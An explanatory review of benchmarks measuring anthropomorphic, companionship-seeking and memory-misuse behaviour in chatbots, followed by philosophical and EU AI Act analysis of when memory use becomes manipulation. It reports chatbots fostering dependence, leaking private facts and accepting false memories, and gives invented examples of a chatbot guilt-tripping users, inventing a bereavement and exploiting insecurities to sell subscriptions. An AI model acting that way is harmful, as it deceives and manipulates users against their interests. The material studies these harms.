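*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test for 14 human-like behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims to have feelings or other inner states, and relationship-building, such as empathy or telling users that their feelings make sense. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot most enjoyed doing as a child, and adapted each to eight situations, two each in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, for a total of 960 openings. In each conversation, another model played the user for five turns. Three judge models from different companies labelled the chatbot's replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it.

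The four models tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly, often building relationships with users and less often claiming to have feelings or bodies. All four groups of behaviour were most common in friendship and life-coaching conversations, so a chatbot that seems restrained when planning a trip may confide more when someone wants company. But many of the opening messages strongly encourage the model to answer as a human would, so the scores don't measure how often such claims occur in ordinary use.

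To check that the test measures something people notice, the researchers had 1,101 people chat with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of these behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the first version 4.0 and the second 3.25. The versions differed in many behaviours at once, so the study can't show which ones caused the difference in ratings.

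### Invitations to companionship

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond when a user treats them as a companion. The researchers derived 31 themes, such as grief, love and preferring the AI to people, from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI. They had three language models write prompts on each theme and kept 368 after removing four poor ones. In one prompt, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them.

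Each model replied once to each prompt. A single judge model, Qwen-3, then rated every reply for four behaviours that encourage companionship (excessive agreement, human-like expression, keeping the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people) and four that set boundaries, such as suggesting human support or refusing to act as a person.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they wrote about loneliness or mental health, where OpenAI's o3-mini set more. A single companionship score would hide this difference. In an updated version, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) report the same overall result with o4-mini and GPT5-mini among the models.

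Of these benchmarks, INTIMA comes closest to measuring unprompted personal questions. Its category for keeping users talking includes follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs, but these can prolong a chat without being personal. A more direct test would be to give the chatbot an ordinary task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and count the questions it asks about the user's life that the task doesn't require.

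### Recall is not restraint

The best-known tests of chatbot memory, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mainly measure how well a model remembers. As Guo and colleagues describe them, LoCoMo tests whether a model can answer questions about long histories, summarise events and continue a dialogue that includes images, while LongMemEval tests whether it can extract facts, combine them across sessions, reason about time and keep up with changes. LongMemEval also checks whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the information, which should catch some invented memories. But a chatbot could get full marks for recalling the date of a user's father's operation and still bring it up when the user asks about spreadsheets.

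*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for excessive personalisation with 1,700 questions, using LoCoMo's conversations as the stored history of 20 users. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS when the user often talks about cooking. Others touch on a familiar subject but don't call for a personalised answer. The rest test whether the model agrees with a mistake or keeps giving similar answers to different questions. Higher scores mean less excessive personalisation.

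The researchers tested six models, each with no memory and with four memory systems. Memory lowered scores by between 26.2% and 61.1%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model with no stored details can't bring them up in the wrong place. The differences between memory systems are more informative. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Memory system | Recall (LoCoMo) | Restraint (OP-Bench) |
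|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

MemOS had by far the best recall, but it showed much less restraint than simple retrieval. A developer who compared these systems on LoCoMo alone would choose MemOS without noticing this weakness. Mem0's recall score is so low that the set-up may have been faulty.

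OP-Bench also has 200 questions built around plausible but false memories. A score of 100 means the model fully resisted them. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 without memory, so a model may accept a false shared past even when it has no stored memories. Testing whether a model accepts false memories is easier than testing whether it invents them unprompted, which requires checking each recollection it claims in ordinary conversations against the notes.

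#### Useful and misplaced memories

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot avoids using stored information that should not affect its answer. In 200 cases, facts from one part of a user's life are irrelevant to a question about another. In another 200, a stored belief could bias an answer that should be objective. A chatbot could pass all of these by ignoring its memory completely, so the benchmark includes 100 more cases in which the model needs a stored fact to answer well. An AI judge scored the replies of 18 models, and the table gives the percentage of cases each model failed.

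| Model | Misplaced memory | Undue agreement | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o seldom brought up memories where they didn't belong, but it also failed to make full use of relevant ones in more than half the cases where it needed them. Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can do fairly well on both, though it still agreed far too readily.

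These percentages are much higher than the failure rates users should expect, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. In the two categories that test for harm, a model also failed a case if any of its three replies was bad. A 53% failure rate under that rule could mean that only about 22% of individual replies were bad, since 1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53.

#### Private facts in messages to other people

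An assistant that writes emails can also reveal what it remembers about a user to other people. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives models invented users with an average of 147 personal facts each, then asks for messages to recipients such as doctors, landlords and loan officers. A model should mention a user's high blood pressure when booking a medical check-up, but not when asking for investment advice. The benchmark uses ten of these users, with about 45 tasks each. It measures how many of the necessary facts a model includes and how many private facts it ever reveals in the wrong message.

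Across five attempts at each task, GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the private facts at least once and included 56.6% of the necessary ones. GPT-4o revealed fewer private facts (14.8%) but also included fewer necessary ones (44.0%). Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1% of the private facts and included 57.6% of the necessary ones. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because it also labelled which facts were appropriate.

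Leaks build up with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the private facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The general rule is:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance per message)ⁿ

where n is the number of messages. A fact with a 1% chance of slipping into each unsuitable message has a 33% chance of appearing in at least one of 40. A developer who checks a few messages could therefore miss a problem that regular users will eventually encounter.

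Training can make these leaks more or less common. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that cut a small model's leak rate on the same benchmark from about 26% to below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that additional training that looks harmless can make a model worse at judging which memories belong in a message. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests whenever they retrain a model, even if the changes seem unrelated to privacy.

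### The trend up to 2025, and newer models

Alongside their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues measured how relationship-seeking behaviour changed across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They collected one reply from each model to each of 100 prompts, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Average scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

The number of models makes it unlikely that a few unusual releases explain the increase. But GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and it may favour the style of some model families. The trend is also across models rather than users, so it doesn't show how much relationship-seeking the average person encounters. And single replies can't show whether a model discloses more as a conversation continues.

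*Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026) tests eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, with measures from AnthroBench, INTIMA and ELEPHANT (a test of social sycophancy). It compares them with people who gave emotional support in an existing collection of conversations. All eight models showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the human supporters, and did more to keep the conversation going. Some of the difference may come from the length of the replies, because Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies are more likely to show any of INTIMA's behaviours.

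These scores use different scales and prompts, so they can't extend the trend to 2026. But they show that newer models can still raise a personal detail at an awkward moment. In one simulated conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks while working on a project, then moved on to schedules and requirements. When the user later mentioned needing to find the project's marking guide, the model advised what to do "if searching starts another panic attack". Some users would find this considerate and others intrusive, and the benchmark can't determine which view is right.

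### Simulated users and gradual change

Tests with simulated users can measure how often a chatbot says it missed the user, but not whether hearing this makes people more attached. Crowdworkers rated AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it talked to, but a simulated user doesn't get lonely, look forward to the next chat or regret what it revealed. A simulated user that welcomes every confession may also lead the chatbot to confess more than it would to someone who found the first one odd.

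Tests with a single message can miss behaviour that appears later. For nine of AnthroBench's 14 behaviours, the behaviour first appeared after the model's opening reply in at least half of the conversations that contained it. Ibrahim and colleagues rightly conclude that testers need longer conversations.

This finding alone doesn't show that the behaviour escalates. Suppose a chatbot has a constant 10% chance of claiming a feeling in each of five replies. About 76% of conversations with such a claim would have their first one after the opening reply, simply because there are four later chances. Better evidence of escalation is that human-like behaviour was more likely in a reply if the previous reply had also shown it, especially for claims about feelings and bodies. But the subject of the conversation could also explain this pattern, since talking about childhood gives a chatbot repeated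 chances to claim it had one.

*Beyond Small Talk* more carefully separates the effect of earlier disclosures from that of the current message. Its simulated users followed set paths, such as moving gradually from small talk to painful subjects or discussing painful subjects throughout. Every path ended with the same message to the model. In 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%), the scores differed reliably, most clearly on whether the model accepted or questioned the user's account. When users returned to small talk after a painful subject, 30 of 38 initial differences were still detectable four messages later, although the typical effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

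Misuse of stored memories seems to depend less on conversation length. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved 150 of their questions to the end of longer conversations, the failure rates stayed close to those for single messages. This makes sense because a memory feature can give the model the relevant note from the start, whereas a confession may need a conversation to prompt it. But even the longer tests cover only minutes of simulated chat, so they are a poor guide to how a companion behaves after months of use.

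### When the judge is also a model

AI judges make these tests practical, since people couldn't easily read hundreds of thousands of replies, but the judges' mistakes can look like differences between models. Guo and colleagues found scoring differences linked to model family even when the judges didn't know which model had written a reply. Taking the majority view of several judges reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but it doesn't help if they all share a bias. The panel in *Beyond Small Talk* has a further weakness, because its three judges were also three of the four models in the experiments on earlier disclosures.

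Agreement with human raters is a useful check on a judge, but it doesn't guarantee accurate labels or failure rates. AnthroBench's judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. If people often disagree about whether a remark claims a feeling, that level of agreement doesn't make the labels reliable. In PersistBench, six people's rankings of eight models closely matched the judge's, with correlations of nearly 0.9 in absolute value. This supports using the judge to rank models, but a judge that was consistently too strict could rank them correctly while overstating every failure rate.

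Tests should use more than one judge, exclude the model under test from judging, and have people label a sample of the actual replies. When the judges disagree, publishing their separate scores is more informative than the average alone. Some questions don't need a judge; for example, a program can check whether a claimed memory matches a stored note if the testers have labelled the facts in both.

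### A paired test of memory and self-disclosure

Testing memory and self-disclosure separately could miss behaviour that appears only when the two are combined. In the running example, the chatbot could say it had been uneasy about the user's father only because it had a stored note about him and was allowed to claim feelings.

Developers could combine existing methods to test for this. The design below is a proposal, not an established standard. It runs the same model on the same cases in four versions, with invented examples of what each might produce when the user asks about her spreadsheet:

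| | Self-disclosure off | Self-disclosure on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | "Which column has the error?" | "Spreadsheets make me nervous too." |
| Memory on | "How did your father's operation go?" | "I've been uneasy about your father since Monday." |

Testers can vary memory and relationship-seeking independently, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial. To vary memory, they can put the same stored notes in the system prompt or leave them out. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes adding notes to the system prompt as the dominant design in current products. Tests of a finished product should use its own memory software, because OP-Bench found large differences between memory systems.

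Testers can turn self-disclosure on or off with written instructions, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for human-like behaviour. Both versions should be equally warm and ask the same number of questions. Instructions can lose their effect during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style in tests by Kirk and colleagues, models controlled by instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while models controlled by steering shifted by less than 0.25. Steering requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers will often have to use instructions and check at the end of each conversation that the model is still following them.

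The cases could come from PersistBench, which has examples of misplaced and useful memories, OP-Bench, which has false ones, and AnthroBench, which has conversations that invite claims of human experience. Adding ordinary tasks would show what the chatbot does when nobody invites self-disclosure. Each case should first use fixed user messages, as *Beyond Small Talk* does for its final message, so that all four versions are tested on the same conversation. A second round with a simulated user could show how the conversation develops when the user can react.

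Suppose testers count replies that claim the chatbot thought or worried about the user between chats. In an invented result, this happens in 1% of replies with both features off, 3% with memory only, 6% with self-disclosure only, and 30% with both. The extra effect of combining them is:

(30 − 6) − (3 − 1) = 22 percentage points

Testing each feature alone would have suggested a combined rate of about 8%, because memory adds 2 points to the original 1% and self-disclosure adds 5. The testers would calculate the same difference for unnecessary personal questions, false memories and badly timed callbacks. They should also report how often each version used a memory when it was needed. Otherwise, the version without memory could look best only because it had no memories to use.

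The same prompt can produce a different reply each time, so every case needs several runs. Testers should average the runs for each case before comparing the four versions, because runs of the same case, like messages from one participant, are not independent. Developers could use the results to decide which combinations to fix or to study with volunteers. Only such a study could show whether a chatbot that expresses worry about a user's father makes her feel closer to it.

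## When a memory feature amounts to manipulation

Testers can count how often a chatbot brings up a user's father at a bad moment, but the count doesn't show whether the chatbot is manipulating her, which depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about the influences in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail among the tactics people call manipulation. Some of these work best in secret, and others are hard to miss.

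Five invented cases show how the main accounts differ. In each, the chatbot uses something the user told it earlier.

- Allergy: She asks for a dinner recipe, and the chatbot leaves out peanuts because she once said she is allergic to them.
- Friday's question: It asks how her father's operation went.
- Goodbye: She says she is going to bed, and it replies, "But you haven't told me how your father is. I've been worried all day."
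- Invented loss: It says that its own father died after a heart operation, then asks what frightens her most.
- Sale: She once confided that she thinks she bores people. When her free messages run out, it says that others may tire of her but it never will, and offers a subscription.

### What the main accounts require

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in her decision-making. They call an influence covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The main harm is to her autonomy, because she can't weigh or resist an influence she doesn't know about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, similarly defines AI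 manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them.

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do to the other person's mind. Beliefs, desires and emotions can all fall short of ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters for her choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. Lying to her does this, and so does making her feel guilty about something harmless, even if she can see what is happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's 2025 version also covers pressure, which works when it gets people to act against their own better judgement.

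Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that whether influence is manipulative depends mainly on why the influencer chose the method. On his view, someone manipulates a person if he wants her to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals any reasons she has for it. A salesman who would use facts or flattery, whichever sold more cars, manipulates his customers in this sense. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness but now calls it indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the older word suggested manipulators are lazy, when many plan their schemes carefully.

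Klenk's account does not make manipulation wrong by definition. Parents often get small children to do things without revealing the reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible. A moral argument against a chatbot therefore has to show more than that the chatbot is manipulative in his sense.

#### Four features to look for in an AI system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include, and ways to look for each, but does not settle on a single definition. The table applies these features to the goodbye.

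| Feature | Meaning | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The system earns more reward in training by changing people in this way | Longer chats increase the reward |
| Intent | The system acts as if it plans how the behaviour will serve an objective | It reliably mentions her father when she leaves, and stops if this no longer keeps her |
| Covertness | She is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | She takes the remark for concern |
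| Harm | She would have been better off overall without it | She loses sleep and gains nothing she values |

All of these are hard to establish. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers disagree about how to measure intent in a machine. Asking a user whether she noticed an influence may lead her to say yes. Judging harm means deciding what is good for her, and the same ten minutes could be a nuisance one night and a comfort on another.

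### Where the accounts agree and divide

The table shows when each account would count a case as manipulation.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | No | No | No |
| Friday's question | If it serves an aim she can't see | If the aim is to make her believe the chatbot worried about her | If the company uses such questions only because they bring people back |
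| Goodbye | Not if she sees what the chatbot is doing | If the aim is to make her feel guilty without cause | If the company keeps the line because it prolongs chats |
| Invented loss | If she doesn't see what the story is for | If the aim is to gain her belief or misplaced sympathy | If the company keeps the story because it draws out confidences |
| Sale | If she doesn't notice the appeal to her insecurity | If the aim is to make a baseless fear feel more serious | If the company keeps the pitch because it sells |

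Remembering a user's allergy is clearly not manipulative, because the chatbot is acting on a reason the user has and would recognise at once. The company may still profit, since people keep using an assistant that remembers what they can't eat. Profit, or an incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense, is therefore not enough to make a use of memory manipulative.

The accounts differ most clearly on the goodbye. The user can probably tell that it is meant to keep her from leaving, so at least that part of the influence isn't hidden. But the guilt has no basis, because nobody has spent the day worrying and she doesn't owe a program news of her father. If she thinks she should sleep and stays anyway, Noggle's later version also counts that as a mistake. Guilt trips are a standard objection to the hidden-influence account. Klenk borrows an example in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter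 that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip, even though his tactic can be perfectly obvious to her.

The chatbot's invented loss can influence her even if she knows, as most adults do, that software has no father. She may feel sympathy, or feel that she should confide something in return, as people do when someone else has disclosed first. She may also not realise that the chatbot told the story to get her to talk. The accounts therefore nearly agree on this case, unless she asked for a story.

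The problem in the sale is how the chatbot uses the memory, not that it has one. Suppose the user had said she was nervous about giving a speech. The chatbot could mention that the paid plan includes speech practice, state the price and add that practising with a friend is free. It would still be using a remembered insecurity to sell something, but it would also give her facts that help her decide. The original pitch gives her no such help, because it treats her unkind belief about herself as true and presents a subscription as the remedy.

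Friday's question, "How did the operation go?", is the hardest case for Klenk's account. If a company includes such questions only because they bring people back, the question is manipulative on his account, even if the user is delighted to be asked. Yet hardly anyone asks a friendly question in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk can reply that manipulation in his sense may be harmless, but then calling the question manipulative tells us little about this case. It makes more sense to ask what else the company does with the answer, and whether the question misleads the user about who or what remembered the operation.

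Marcia Baron's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a way to make that further judgement. She holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that the presumption doesn't apply in some settings and that a more important consideration outweighs it in others. The presumption may not apply to a question that cheers the user up and costs her nothing, but the sale can't be excused in this way.

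### Memory as a service and as continuity

A chatbot without memory can also treat people badly, if only by making them explain a painful diagnosis every time they ask for help. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman who talks to a chatbot in a café as she would to an old friend. It reassured her when she lost her job, and later became forgetful and shallow until the problem was fixed. The relationship she values includes a history she can refer to, and a rule against chatbots mentioning personal details from past conversations would take that away, just as a bad update would.

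Some people also find it easier to tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell another person. Klenk calls this a new form of expressive privacy, the freedom to speak openly without being judged. This privacy depends on strict limits on what the company does with the information. With those limits in place, memory lets a person return to a difficult subject without starting again.

Memory can also help people resist an influence. Suppose a user says on Monday that she has been sleeping badly and wants to stop chatting at eleven. On Friday at eleven, the chatbot reminds her of this. The reminder is personal, draws on a worry and may well change what she does, but it works by reminding her of her own reason for stopping. If every deliberate influence counted as manipulation, this reminder would too. Carroll and colleagues reject such broad definitions because almost every AI system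 influences its users, and some are designed to, such as a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

But a good purpose does not excuse every method. If the chatbot said at eleven that it would be heartbroken to see her tired, it would be using baseless guilt to serve the same goal. The guilt is unnecessary because the plain reminder would work for the reason she gave.

### Knowing that it is software

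A user who knows that she is talking to software won't think that a person is worrying about her father, but she may not know that the company tested several replies to goodbyes and chose the one that kept people in the conversation longest. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that the hidden-influence account has to specify what must be hidden, which could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. An AI label discloses only that a machine wrote the words, so even on this account it doesn't rule out manipulation.

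A user might be manipulated even if she also knows about the testing. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises the targeting and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the advertisers have manipulated her, and that her understanding of the advertisements makes this worse, if anything.

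Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that once someone knows about an influence, she can weigh it like any other factor in her decision, so the decision is hers even if she makes it for a bad reason. Carroll and colleagues similarly classify an influence she is aware of as persuasion if she meaningfully agrees to it and as coercion if she doesn't.

Neither description fits the goodbye very well. Noticing a guilt trip isn't agreeing to it, and the user isn't coerced, since she can close the app and nothing bad will happen. She recognises the tactic and resents it, but stays for another ten minutes because leaving feels unkind. "Manipulation" is the ordinary word for this, but it is hard to apply under the hidden-influence account because she can see the tactic.

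Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a user who notices it is not being manipulated. A company could send the same message to two people and manipulate only the less observant one. This would also encourage the company to teach users to spot its tricks instead of giving them up. A defender could say that the company tried to manipulate both users and succeeded with one. That is more plausible, but as Klenk notes, it gives up the claim that manipulation requires successful concealment.

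There is also a practical reason to doubt that knowing a chatbot is software protects people. Klenk argues in a 2025 chapter that people experience a chatbot's words as human expression without believing that a human is behind them, much as people can be frightened by a film even when they know how it works. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companion apps keep people after they mean to leave by provoking curiosity and reactance, the urge to push back against being manipulated. Someone who notices the tactic may stay to object to it. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, telling participants that their partner was an AI reduced closeness but did not prevent it.

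This affects how researchers should look for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures manipulation by shifts in belief, building on evidence that AI agents with hidden incentives can change people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations. This measure could detect a chatbot that talks a user into buying the wrong insurance, but it would miss the goodbye, which changes when she goes to bed and may not change any of her beliefs.

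### What consent to storage covers

A user who turns on a memory feature agrees to let the company keep what she says and use it to improve later replies. One could argue that this consent covers emotional uses too. She chose to mention her father, she wants replies that suit her, and friends don't ask permission before referring to something she told them. Asking for consent before every such reference would make the feature unusable.

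The comparison with friends supports Friday's question much better than the sale. A friend who uses his memory that she feels boring to sell her something betrays a confidence, even though she was happy for him to remember it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. On that view, what the user agreed to depends on what she thought the chatbot was for. People confide in companion chatbots for comfort and tell assistants things to get help, and a sales pitch that exploits an insecurity serves neither purpose.

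Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and Carroll and colleagues note that people can't consent to an influence they don't know about. The user may have agreed in January to let the company store what she says, but she did not agree to let the chatbot make up a bereavement to get her to say more. If memory was on by default, she may have given even that first permission only by never opening the settings.

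People can, however, consent to influence itself. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more maths. Similarly, a smoker could ask a chatbot to remind her of her father's heart disease whenever she says she wants a cigarette. The chatbot would be using a painful memory to influence her emotionally, but with her permission. That permission would not cover using the same memory to keep her talking or to sell her life insurance.

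Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how much time they want to spend, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A companion could similarly ask a user whether she wants it to bring up family worries at bedtime. If she says no, a goodbye that mentions them is much easier to judge. Asking afterwards is less reliable, because a user who has come to depend on the companion may approve of the dependence it encouraged. The company also has a conflict of interest, because some honest answers would reduce its income.

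### When training rewarded engagement

Noggle's account assumes that somebody is trying to lead somebody else astray. This describes a fraudster using a chatbot, but a product can end up guilt-tripping people without anyone intending it. Suppose a company's software tests two replies to goodbyes, using each one 10,000 times. After "Sleep well", 800 people send another message. After a reply that mentions a worry the person once shared, 2,400 do. The software then uses the reply about the worry with everyone. No employee decided to make people feel guilty, and perhaps none has read the reply.

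Klenk (2024) discusses automated tests of this kind and argues that the company can still act manipulatively, because it wanted an effect and didn't care how its software achieved it. Baron similarly argues that a human manipulator need only aim to get what he wants and be reckless about the means, and may be unaware of this aim. The company has a good defence only if it took reasonable care to find out what its software was learning to do.

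We can also apply Klenk's test to the reply's function, without reference to anyone's state of mind. If the company keeps the reply because it prolongs chats, and would keep it whether or not it gave people a reason to stay, then its function is manipulative. Noggle's account can adapt too, though less easily. In his 1996 version, the standards for the target's beliefs and emotions are the influencer's own, and a language model may have no opinion about how guilty a person should feel. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which we could call the guilt baseless whatever the chatbot or the company thinks.

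Carroll and colleagues describe incentives with diagrams that trace how a system's actions lead to its reward. For the goodbye, the path would be:

mention of her father → guilt → longer chat → higher reward

The system has an incentive to make her feel guilty because her guilt can help it earn reward. Rewarding users' approval instead of time spent doesn't solve the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a model trained to win approval has an incentive to win it by any means that works, including manipulation.

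A model could also produce the line by accident, imitating guilt trips in its training data without being rewarded for it. Carroll and colleagues would distinguish this from a systematic pattern. Developers could test which it is by training a copy of the model in a simulation where mentioning a family worry makes people leave sooner. If the copy drops the line, that suggests the original used it to prolong chats. If the copy keeps it, imitation is a better explanation.

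Whether a system has learnt that guilt works or causes guilt by accident matters for blame and for prediction, since a system that has learnt this will use guilt again. It matters much less to the user, who loses the same amount of sleep either way. A company also has a weaker excuse for the accidental version once it has read complaints about it and left it in place.

### Fictions that people choose

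Many people use companion chatbots to take part in a story. If a user creates a widowed fisherman and he says he misses his wife, nobody has deceived the user. Deception normally involves intending to make someone believe something false, and the user knows the wife never existed. Any sadness she feels is no more obviously a mistake than crying at a film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions drama and games as settings where playing on emotions or misleading people may not be wrong at all.

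Romance makes the argument stronger. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves behaviour we could fairly call manipulation, and that people who value their autonomy would not necessarily reject it. A user might want a companion who flirts, sulks a little and claims to have counted the hours. Telling her every few minutes that it didn't count them would spoil something she chose and treat her as confused when she isn't.

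But choosing a fiction means agreeing only to what happens within it. If the fisherman begs her not to leave while she is enjoying the scene, his pleading is part of the story. If she says she has to collect her daughter from school, she has stepped out of the story, and further pleading affects her actual life. The same is true when a jealous character recommends a subscription, because she would pay for it with real money.

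The user's permission also applies more clearly to the character's past than to her own. She agreed that the fisherman could have a made-up childhood, but not that he could make up things about her, such as a night when she supposedly told him about her father's first heart attack. A companion that invents a shared past the story doesn't need could make her trust it more or doubt her own memory.

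In the original Friday example, the user had asked an assistant for help with a spreadsheet. She had not set up a character, so the assistant's remark that it had been uneasy since Monday was untrue. We tolerate small untruths like this from people. A friend may say he has thought about her father all day when he thought about him once. Christian Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to humans. Scale is one reason to agree with him, because a company can tell the same lie to millions of people every night and keep whichever wording works best, while the friend tells it once, to someone he cares about.

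A harder case falls between these two. A lonely user may begin by choosing a story and, after a year, rely on the character's affection as if it were real, without ever saying that she believes in it. Nobody has told her anything she didn't ask to hear. Klenk worries in his 2025 chapter that such attachments lack an appropriate basis, but it doesn't follow that the company deceived her. It would be fairer to judge the company by what it does with her reliance, such as whether it lets her take a break without an emotional protest from the character.

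### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law bans some manipulation by AI outright, but its test is much narrower than the philosophical accounts. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). All of these conditions have to be met:

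1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. This is reasonably likely to cause her or someone else significant harm.

The word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper written before the final text, proposed interpreting the word in terms of incentives, intent and covertness, so that it would cover systematic manipulation by an AI system but not accidents. The European Commission gives its own interpretation of the ban in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to DLA Piper's summary of the February 2025 draft, the ban can apply even if no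 human intended to deceive anyone, as long as the system uses the techniques. On that reading, a company could not escape the ban simply by showing that its software learned to guilt-trip users on its own.

The guidelines rely on EU consumer law to interpret "material distortion". They also require a plausible link between the distortion and the harm, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A chatbot's dishonest technique therefore meets this standard only if it impaired a user's decision and harm was a likely result.

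Applied to the five cases, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Case | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | No | No | No |
| Friday's question | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Goodbye | Plausibly | Possibly, about when to stop | Not from a few minutes, but possible if it sustains damaging use |
| Invented loss | Yes, if she takes the story as true | Possibly, about whether to confide | Possible if someone could use the confidence for fraud or blackmail |
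| Sale | Plausibly | Possibly, about whether to pay | Unlikely for one cheap subscription, but possible with ruinous spending |

The Act's harm condition excludes most of what the philosophers would call manipulation. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone, since people object to it even when it leaves them better off. The Act does not ban a harmless guilt trip, and it bans dark patterns (designs that trick or wear down users) only when they are likely to cause significant harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* made the ban sound broader than it is by reporting that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money, which is true only in serious cases.

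Small harms can add up. If the goodbye keeps a user for one extra minute every night, she loses about six hours a year, which few people would call significant harm. An extra hour every night would take 365 hours a year, much of it from her sleep. Nobody has shown that such appeals have effects of that size, and De Freitas and colleagues call for long-term studies of repeated exposure and whether it causes psychological harm. Without such studies, a regulator would find it hard to prove the harm condition against a companion app except in an extreme individual case.

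Telling users that they are talking to an AI, even with a prominent label, does not exempt a company from the ban in Article 5. Privacy World explains that the Act's duty to tell them applies in addition to the ban. A chatbot with no label could therefore break the labelling rule without breaking Article 5.

The guidelines are not binding. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means and that each case needs its own assessment. The table could therefore be too strict or too lenient, especially about the goodbye, where the technique is obvious and the harm accumulates slowly.

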